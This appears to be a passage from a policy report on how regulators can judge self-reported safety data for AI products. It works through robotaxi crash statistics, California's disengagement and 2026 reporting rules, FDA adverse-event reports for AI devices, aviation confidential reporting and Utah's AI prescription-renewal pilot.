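The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. If none of 1,250 patients taking a drug has a particular side effect, the bound is 0.24% even if the true rate is one in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how official guidance in drug regulation uses 3/n to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after approval, which makes some of them look more common than they are.

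The rule also works only if somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before interpreting a count of zero. If a company's monitoring catches only half of all harmful events, 250 cases with no detected harm support an upper bound of about 2.4% rather than 1.2%.

Similar uncertainty applies when the count is not zero. Suppose an AI agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases. The true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%, so the result cannot show whether the AI meets a 90% standard. With 950 agreements in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 93% to 96%, and the AI clearly passes. Ten times as many cases make the range only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

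### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 the research institute RAND used the same reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. According to RAND, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

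A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

The test is also hard for a good car to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

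Less severe outcomes happen more often, so claims about them can be tested with far less driving. RAND put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would support the same kind of claim about injuries. Studies of robotaxis therefore concentrate on injuries and airbag deployments.

The answer also depends on the baseline. RAND used deaths on all roads, but the robotaxis in the IIHS study stayed off freeways. On the streets in that study, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and at that rate the rule requires about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only about one over that distance and would have had none about a third of the time, so Waymo's zero is very weak evidence about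 deaths.

In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, said that nobody yet had enough data to know anything about fatalities and that Waymo would need a billion miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company agrees that it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result on deaths. It does not report deaths separately but includes them in its figures for "serious injury or worse".

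### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's own researchers carried out the latest peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark on all three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse.

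They also divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with an injury were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the eleven types.

The researchers built the human baseline in several steps:

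1. They took police records of crashes, and official estimates of miles driven, from the places where Waymo operates.
2. They kept only passenger vehicles, and only the kinds of road that Waymo's cars used, which excluded freeways.
3. They raised the human injury figures to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes. They made no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
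4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

Waymo updates the comparison on its website. Over 271.3 million miles, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure implies about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Treating the benchmark as exact gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 99% for that reduction.

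Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below a benchmark of 3.77 that is corrected for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the advantage.

Geography seems to matter more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably reflects where people were driving, because the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's benchmark is better matched but relies more on modelling. Using it, Waymo puts the reduction in San Francisco at 90%. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a 76% reduction for injury crashes, and only 35%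 for all crashes that people would or might report to the police. All three results favour Waymo, but a regulator's estimate of how much safer the cars are would depend heavily on which one it used.

Critics also object that Waymo's record is tiny next to that of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the IIHS study. Waymo replies that the smaller group determines almost all of the uncertainty, and the arithmetic supports this. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's count of 64 crashes has a standard error of about 8, or 12.5%, which accounts for nearly all of that interval, so more human data would barely narrow it.

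The objection is stronger for small subgroups. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The study found only three crashes with cyclists, and the interval for that rate ran from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate.

Waymo's cars are also often empty when they crash, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. In the main IIHS comparison, 48% of the driverless Waymo crashes involved an empty Waymo. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone among all companies' driverless cars with the share among human drivers, and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence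 against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, but it doesn't show how much smaller the reduction in injuries would be if every car carried a passenger.

Critics also complain that the average driver is too easy to beat. Waymo says the average is the right benchmark for measuring the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both points are fair, but a regulator may still want to hold a machine to a higher standard because it can't drive drunk.

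Waymo's authorship also made the early results less credible. An observer quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside evaluations would be more credible, but pointed out that the data were available and "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS study has since provided an outside evaluation using a different method, although it still had to use Waymo's figures for miles driven. The study required reducing 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then reading the descriptions by hand, which it concludes cannot continue as fleets grow.

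Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than average human drivers in the places studied. The size of the advantage is less certain, and the results do not carry over to other companies or to cities with snow.

### When a metric becomes a target

Companies in these studies had limited reason to adjust their behaviour to the exact definitions. They have more reason to do so once a permit depends on a number. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

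A company can raise an AI's agreement rate without improving the AI or reporting anything false. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 prescription renewals. It agrees with physicians on 99% of 900 routine requests and 60% of 100 difficult ones, for an overall rate of 95.1%. If the company starts sending the difficult requests straight to a physician, the AI's rate rises to 99%. The change may well be good for patients, but the 99% is not evidence that the AI could handle difficult requests alone.

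Robotaxi companies could lower their crashes per mile by driving more on quiet streets at night. A company judged on how often its test drivers take over from the software could tell them to take over less often, which might make the tests more dangerous.

The usual defence is **paired metrics**, chosen so that gaming one figure shows up in the other. In the prescription example, the regulator would ask for the share of requests that the AI decided itself alongside its rate of agreement. The share would fall from 100% to 90% as the rate of agreement rose. Crashes per mile could be reported with a breakdown of miles by street type, time of day and whether anyone was in the car. The second metric has to measure whatever the company would sacrifice to improve the first, so a regulator should work out how the company could game the first metric before choosing the second.

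The other common defence is to **fix definitions before anyone sees the data**. A company that can choose definitions afterwards has many chances to find a flattering result. If it tests eleven independent crash types and none truly differs from the human rate, there is a 43% chance that at least one will appear to differ at the 95% confidence level.

Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first and runs each comparison only when earlier calculations suggest there are enough miles to detect a difference. This gives outsiders some protection against selective reporting, but less than a permit rule would, because Waymo can change its methods. It says it describes any changes and their effects. A regulator could require a company that changes a definition to report under both the old and new versions for a year, so that a change in method is not mistaken for a change in safety.

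When no single definition is clearly right, a regulator can ask for results under several. Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers under twelve combinations of definitions and weightings, and treated a difference as real only if it appeared in all twelve. Two differences did. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. To fake such a result, a company would have to game all twelve versions at once, which is much harder than gaming one.

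## Why self-reported safety data often tells a regulator little

Most of the safety figures that regulators receive about AI products are *self-reported data*, meaning that the regulated company defines, collects or compiles them itself. An argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed in 1981 suggests that this need not matter much. Companies with good results want to publicise them, so a regulator can assume that a company that keeps quiet has something to hide. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

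### Why silence seldom reveals bad results

Suppose companies' harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10 incidents per million uses, and a regulator knows this but not which company has which rate. If no company published its rate, the regulator would assume each had the average rate of 5. Any company with a rate below 5 would then gain by publishing it. The remaining companies would then average 7.5, so those with rates between 5 and 7.5 would gain by publishing too. The average among the companies that hadn't published would keep rising until only the worst had no reason to publish.

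The argument has four premises:

1. Each company knows its own rate, and the regulator knows that it does.
2. A company can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can check what it publishes.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. Readers infer the worst from silence.

All four are doubtful for AI safety data. A company may not have measured its rate of harm. If a regulator might assume that a company that reports nothing doesn't know its rate, a company that suspects its rate is high has a reason not to measure it.

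The second premise, that outsiders can check what a company reports, probably fails most often. Anyone can time a laptop's battery, but outsiders cannot count how many of a million private chatbot conversations went wrong. A company with 9 failures per million can therefore report 2, and a company that really has 2 cannot distinguish itself from the first.

Publishing can also hurt a company by leading to lawsuits, bad press and help for competitors. If that harm is as bad for a company as being thought to have 2 more incidents per million, every company with a rate above 6 will stay silent. The silent companies then average 8, so for a company with a rate of exactly 6, the benefit of not being thought 2 incidents worse only offsets the harm from publishing. In this example, 40% of companies publish nothing, and the regulator learns only that their rates are between 6 and 10.

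Readers don't always assume the worst when a company stays silent, either. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people were not suspicious enough of players who withheld information. If half of readers assume a silent company is average, a third of the companies in the example can gain by staying silent, even when publishing is free. Readers may also not realise anything is missing. Someone reading about the 27 losses of control that OpenAI had disclosed could not have known there were more than 50 others.

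A reporting condition deals with silence directly, by making it a breach. It doesn't make the figures any easier to check or interpret. Reports that companies must file can still fail to inform in several ways:

- The company has discretion over which events count.
- The report gives a count of events without the amount of use.
- The company collects its data where the task is easy.
- Different companies use different definitions.
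- Some events go unnoticed or unreported.
- The important details are in free text, which nobody can add up.

### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing driverless cars, ran into most of these problems. From 2014 it required companies to report their *disengagements* once a year, along with the miles they had driven in autonomous mode. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* quotes the definition of a disengagement, which was a deactivation of autonomous mode either because the technology had failed or because "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately.

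Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies. Hawkins (2020), in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, collected the figures for 2019:

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 12.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 0.154 |
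| Zoox | 67,000 | 36 | 0.537 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 38.8 |

Tesla comes first because it drove a single demonstration route around its headquarters. By the 3/n rule, no disengagements in 12.2 miles is compatible with a true rate as high as about 246 per 1,000 miles, six times Lyft's. Waymo's lead over Cruise could also be chance. Even if both companies had counted disengagements the same way on the same streets, the 95% confidence interval for Cruise's rate would run from 20% below Waymo's to 46% above it.

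Companies did not count disengagements in the same way. A test driver might take over to avoid a crash, to reassure a nervous cyclist, or to take a lunch break. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, said that some of its disengagements were a courtesy to other drivers or a cautious reaction, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Each company decided for itself whether "safe operation" required such a takeover. A company whose cars drive 100,000 miles might have 200 takeovers, of which 10 prevented a likely crash and 40 were cautious. It would report a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 miles if it counted only the 10, 0.5 if it also counted the cautious takeovers, and 2 if it counted them all.

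Even the California DMV was inconsistent about what its rule covered. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but companies had been working from a narrower definition.

Driving conditions also differed. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, while Waymo did most of its California testing around its campus in suburban Mountain View. The reports left out driving in other states, although most of Waymo's fleet was in Phoenix. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Hawkins, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives they create. He said a company that wanted to look good could drive a lot of easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere.

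The companies' goals also affected the count. Engineers who want to find faults will send a car where it is likely to struggle, which raises its disengagement rate. Waymo said its California driving was mainly for engineering development and had little to do with how its cars performed in Phoenix (Lienert and Vengattil, 2020, *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement*).

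The rule required companies to describe the weather, traffic and other circumstances of each disengagement in enough detail to explain what triggered it, which might have helped readers interpret the counts. But according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, companies had no guidance on how to word the descriptions, which made the data misleading. A decade after the rule began, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) was still developing an initial list of causes for sorting the descriptions.

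Aurora's disengagement rate was 140 times Waymo's. A single software fault, which Aurora later fixed, caused a quarter of its disengagements. Without them, its rate would still have been about 7.9 per 1,000 miles. Aurora was a young company with nine cars registered in California, and its software probably needed human intervention more often than Waymo's. But the gap also reflects differences in definitions, routes and purpose, and the reports provide no way to separate these from differences in software.

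The companies themselves criticised the disengagement metric. Waymo said it gave no relevant insight, and Cruise called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Chris Urmson, Aurora's co-founder and a former head of Waymo's self-driving programme, wrote that the numbers meant little without a clear definition of a disengagement. Mark Rosekind of Zoox, a former head of NHTSA, pointed out that miles on congested streets are not equal to miles on freeways.

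Aurora came near the bottom of the table, so it had an obvious reason to dislike it. Waymo and Cruise had two of the best records, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as self-serving. But a year earlier, when the figures suited it, Waymo (2019) had publicised a 50% fall in its disengagement rate. By 2020 its rate had improved again, but its lead over Cruise had almost gone. Its cars had travelled more than twice as far between disengagements as Cruise's in 2018, but only 8% farther in 2019. A critic quoted by Claims Journal (2020) thought the companies' objections were valid but that some came across as disingenuous, because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

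The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the last annual reports under the old rule, says such reports were not designed for comparing companies. It adds that companies did not have to report disengagements for cars under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The reporting duty therefore ended just as a company began carrying paying passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. In the year to November 2025, all companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the state.

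### What California has required since April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that abolished disengagement reports. An earlier draft would have kept the reports but made them monthly and added the software version and a detailed list of causes. Manufacturers opposed any expansion, arguing that disengagements were the available measure least directly connected to safety, and the DMV accepted that argument.

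The replacements depend on the permit type. The table follows the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial service and the last draft the California DMV (2026) published before adoption for testing.

| Item | Testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | By federal deadlines | By federal deadlines |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver is on board | Quarterly, but only for cars that need a person ready to take over |
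| Immobilizations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, if driverless |
| Miles | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular reports |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours of receipt | Within 72 hours of receipt |

Crash reports now use the federal definition and format, so companies can no longer apply different rules in California. They also cover commercial service, and companies must keep filing them even if the federal government withdraws its own reporting requirement. The DMV receives the full report, including any details the federal government redacts before publication. Companies still write the descriptions themselves, and the reports still leave out minor crashes below the federal threshold.

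**System failures** are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company must report each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the software from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that the failure would have ended harmlessly. Takeovers made out of courtesy or for a lunch break don't count.

The company still decides what caused the takeover. In October 2021 the software in a Pony.ai test car shut down because of a rounding error, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. That was plainly a malfunction. But suppose a car detects a cyclist, wrongly predicts that she will stop, and keeps going until the test driver brakes. One company might call this a failure, while another might say that the software worked as designed and the driver was being careful. The second company's count would leave out the kind of mistake a regulator wants to know about.

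The new form avoids the problem of free text but records less detail. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has nine numbered causes, such as "software issue", "weather conditions" and "construction". Anyone can count the codes, but the software code covers both an outdated map and a failure to recognise a pedestrian. The abandoned draft would have separated errors of mapping, perception, prediction and planning. The form also has no field for the software version, so the DMV would have to ask for it to tell whether an update had caused a rise in failures.

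**Immobilizations** are more objective. One occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The company reports where it happened, how long the car was stopped, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Under the old rules, the DMV knew of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). San Francisco's transport authority had warned in 2023 that the public reported only a fraction of them, because most happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stopped car.

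The definition of immobilization leaves out some serious stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and city dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. Under the rule, a car that waits ten minutes and then drives on by itself, even after advice from a remote assistant, has not been immobilized, so many of those stops might not have counted. A commercial robotaxi that malfunctions and parks safely at the kerb counts as neither an immobilization nor a system failure, because it is not in a traffic lane and companies report system failures only for cars that have a person ready to take over.

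Companies report the miles they drive in commercial service as well as in testing, which lets the DMV calculate events per mile. Because the reports do not divide those miles by type of road or time of day, the DMV cannot tell from them whether a company has chosen easy conditions. Companies must give the location of most events to within about 11 metres, so the DMV can map where a fleet's cars get stuck, but it cannot calculate from these reports how often they get stuck per mile downtown.

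**Hard braking** has the most precise definition. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Software can find every such event in the car's records, so companies have little discretion over what to count. The DMV chose the 35-mile-an-hour threshold because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it did not want to count sensible reactions as faults. But California's usual limit on residential streets is 25 miles an hour, so most braking for children and cyclists there will go unrecorded. The regular reports also stop when a company moves from testing to commercial service, which was the main gap in the old rule too.

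**Police notices** are the only item created outside the company. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the company must send it to the DMV. The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that police have no clear way to confirm that the company has done this. If there is no traffic stop, the officer must send the DMV a copy. The rules set no penalty for receiving a notice, and the number of notices will depend on how many officers are watching.

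Companies must also file a report when nothing has happened. If a company with a deployment permit submits misleading data, the DMV can suspend or revoke the permit or restrict the service, for example by cutting the fleet. The new data should be much easier to add up and compare than disengagements were. But the data still depend on the company to recognise most events, and the regular reports contain less about commercial driving than about testing. The monthly test reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, so by December 2026 there were at most a few months of data to judge them by.

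### Adverse-event reports for AI medical devices

Compulsory reporting has a longer history for medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report such deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, and several research teams have searched it for devices that use AI.

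For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat, Fong and Ratwani read 429 reports about AI-enabled medical devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 reports (25%), while another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share in which AI might have been involved could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, a range too wide to show whether AI was a minor source of trouble or the main one.

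Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports to 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and many reports lacked basic information. Most of the other devices had no reports. They may have been safe, or hospitals may have rarely used them or failed to notice when they went wrong. The database does not record how often anyone uses a device, and the FDA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is.

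AI errors are especially easy to miss. A nurse hears an alarm when an infusion pump stops, but when software misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and a year later nobody may connect the patient's cancer with the software. The FDA's form adds to the difficulty because reporters have to choose between death, injury and malfunction, and a decline in an AI device's accuracy may not look like a malfunction in any single case. Babic and colleagues point out that such a decline can happen simply because the device's patients differ from those in its training data.

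The reports were more useful for learning what goes wrong. Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2023), in *More than algorithms*, classified 266 events involving AI devices. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm. These percentages describe the reports rather than everything that happened in hospitals, but they still give a regulator good reason to ask manufacturers how their devices handle poor images.

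### What aviation learns from confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the crew of another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

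The US government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has taken confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, their regulator. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way.

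These protections give pilots a reason to report incidents, whereas a company that reports one to its regulator may lose its permit. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and in many of them the reporter explains what a crew misunderstood and why. If a confusing chart causes the same mistake in several cockpits, NASA can alert the FAA after reading only a few accounts of it.

The reports cannot show how common a problem is, as NASA warns. People choose whether to file, and pilots have more reason to file if they think a controller noticed their mistake. If reports of an error doubled after a safety campaign, pilots might be making the error more often or might just be more willing to admit it.

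An AI regulator could not simply give companies the protection that pilots get when they report their own mistakes. Pilots report as individuals, and the penalties they avoid are modest. A company's safety figures help determine whether it may operate at all, so a regulator that promised never to act on them would defeat the purpose of the reporting condition. But the regulator could offer confidentiality to test drivers, remote assistants and clinicians who describe what went wrong, and have a separate body receive their accounts. The company would still have to report its counts to the regulator and answer for them.

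### When self-reports do inform

The strongest comparisons of Waymo with human drivers also depend on self-reports, since the company supplies both its crash reports and its mileage. They are much more useful to a regulator than disengagement reports were, mainly because a crash usually leaves evidence outside the company, while nobody outside the car knows whether a test driver took over just to be polite. The other driver, the police or an insurer may have a record of a crash, so a company that left out a serious one would risk being caught.

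A company's report of a failure is more credible than a report of none, because companies have little reason to invent failures. A report that a company's car stopped on a railway line, for example, is probably true, but a report of no such stops could mean that none occurred, that nobody noticed, or that the company interpreted the definition in its own favour. Similarly, in the model reports that AI developers publish, the disclosure of a dangerous behaviour is better evidence than a statement that the developer found none.

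A company's figures can also show a trend if its definitions and operating conditions stay the same. Cruise's cars travelled 5,205 miles between disengagements in 2018 and 12,221 in 2019, mostly in the same city. This increase is better evidence that Cruise improved than the 2019 table is that Waymo was superior. But Cruise could have started counting fewer takeovers as disengagements. To rule that out, the DMV would have needed records of the takeovers that Cruise decided not to report.

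## Utah's agreements with companies whose AI prescribes medicine

Utah has physicians review the decisions of AI prescribing systems, and the companies report the *concordance rate*, which is the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. This review is possible because a prescription renewal leaves a file that a second person can read. When a test driver takes over from a driverless car, by contrast, the company may hold the only record of why.

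*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots with four companies: Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI. Doctronic's pilot is the oldest and has the fullest public record.

### What Utah waived for Doctronic

The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax state rules for individual companies through agreements. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign each agreement. According to the office, every agreement must specify the limits on what the company may do, the safeguards, what consumers must be told and what the company must report. The statute also requires the office to audit each company while its agreement is in force. In a 2026 bill, the legislature added a definition of "audit" borrowed from the state's public records law.

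Doctronic and the state signed their agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025. Without it, an AI that authorised a prescription renewal would have been practising a licensed profession without a licence. The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce the licensing requirement against Doctronic's AI, or against a physician who lends their name to its renewals without dealing with the patient. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

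Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of dispensing records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the case fits the guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

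### What Doctronic has to report

Each monthly report must include:

- how many renewal requests the AI accepted and how many it denied;
- how many of each a physician reviewed, with a separate agreement rate for acceptances and denials;
- information about users' complaints;
- trends that the company's own physicians have noticed;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with identifying details removed.

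The separate agreement rates are the best-drafted part of the list. A combined rate could be high even if physicians rejected many of the AI's denials, as long as denials were rare. The office can compare the random excerpts with the totals, although the company draws the sample itself.

The clause on harm is weaker. Doctronic must report any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but it has no deadline for doing so and no duty to contact patients after a renewal. Someone who suffers internal bleeding three weeks later will probably go to a hospital, which may never tell Doctronic. The agreement partly makes up for this by requiring Doctronic to tell every patient how to complain to the state, which gives the office one source of information that the company doesn't control.

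The office publishes the signed agreements, which include the full list of drugs and the metrics each company must report to the state. It classifies a company's application as a protected record, which limits public access to it. Doctronic's proposal, including its safety plan and review phases, is still public because it forms part of the published agreement. The office also posts summaries of Doctronic's reports, and people can request unpublished records under the state's records law. Before November 30 each year, the office must give the legislature a public report on its findings and the agreements in place.

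### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduces physicians' review of the AI in three steps:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, it is a large reduction from the signed terms.

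The last phase would often miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000. A 5% sample would contain none of the month's ten mistakes about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them all more than a third of the time. Physicians would do better to review a larger share of prescriptions for riskier drugs than to spread the same effort evenly.

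The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase. The first phase measures the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement gives no number for any benchmark, and it does not specify whether a higher approval rate is better.

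The agreement specifies how many patients it takes to complete a phase, but no result that would stop the AI from advancing. The AI can't move to phase 2 without the office's approval, but Doctronic has no way to know what result would be good enough, and neither does anyone checking whether the office applied a consistent standard.

Leaving the numbers out made some sense, because in October 2025 nobody had data on how this AI handled renewals or how often physicians would agree with one another about them. Any pass mark would have been partly a guess. The state could still have agreed on a method, such as measuring how often physicians agreed in the first hundred cases and requiring the AI to match that rate in the rest.

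### What the 250 counts

The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gives the same figure. Becker's Hospital Review and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. The office says that the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, and that it later amended the agreement so that each group advances separately. The press reports suggest that the new rule already applied, or that the company was already following it, when the state announced the pilot.

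A count of 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients. A patient with three chronic conditions may need three renewals, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second one. Renewals for the same patient are also not fully independent, because if the AI misunderstands the patient's medical history, it may make the same mistake in each one.

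Counting by group matters more, because under the original terms the AI could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after a record made up almost entirely of other drugs. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the first 250 prescriptions would include about five of them, and five renewals without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate as high as 45%. After 250 blood thinner renewals without a mistake, the upper bound would be 1.2%, by the 3/n rule.

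The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, physicians have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can leave the first phase. The change is a clear improvement, but the groups are still broad. "Mental Health and Brain Health" includes the antidepressant sertraline, the dementia drug donepezil and melatonin, so the group could advance with very few dementia cases.

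### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. It escalated the other 28%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that gives:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
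|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Escalate (28) | 19.3 | 8.7 |

Overall, the physicians and the AI agreed in about 85% of cases. Because both favoured renewal most of the time, they would have agreed in about 61% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.61, well above chance but far from complete agreement. (This treats a physician who called an escalation overly cautious as one who would have renewed.)

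An unnecessary escalation delays a patient, while an unjustified renewal could injure one. Most of the AI's disagreements were on the side of caution, and a physician caught the others before the prescription went out. Doctronic rated the risk of the disagreements using a previously published scale. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, none of the cases Doctronic reported in about the first three months of the pilot rated higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

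When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. The second physician must therefore have found the renewal appropriate in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed.

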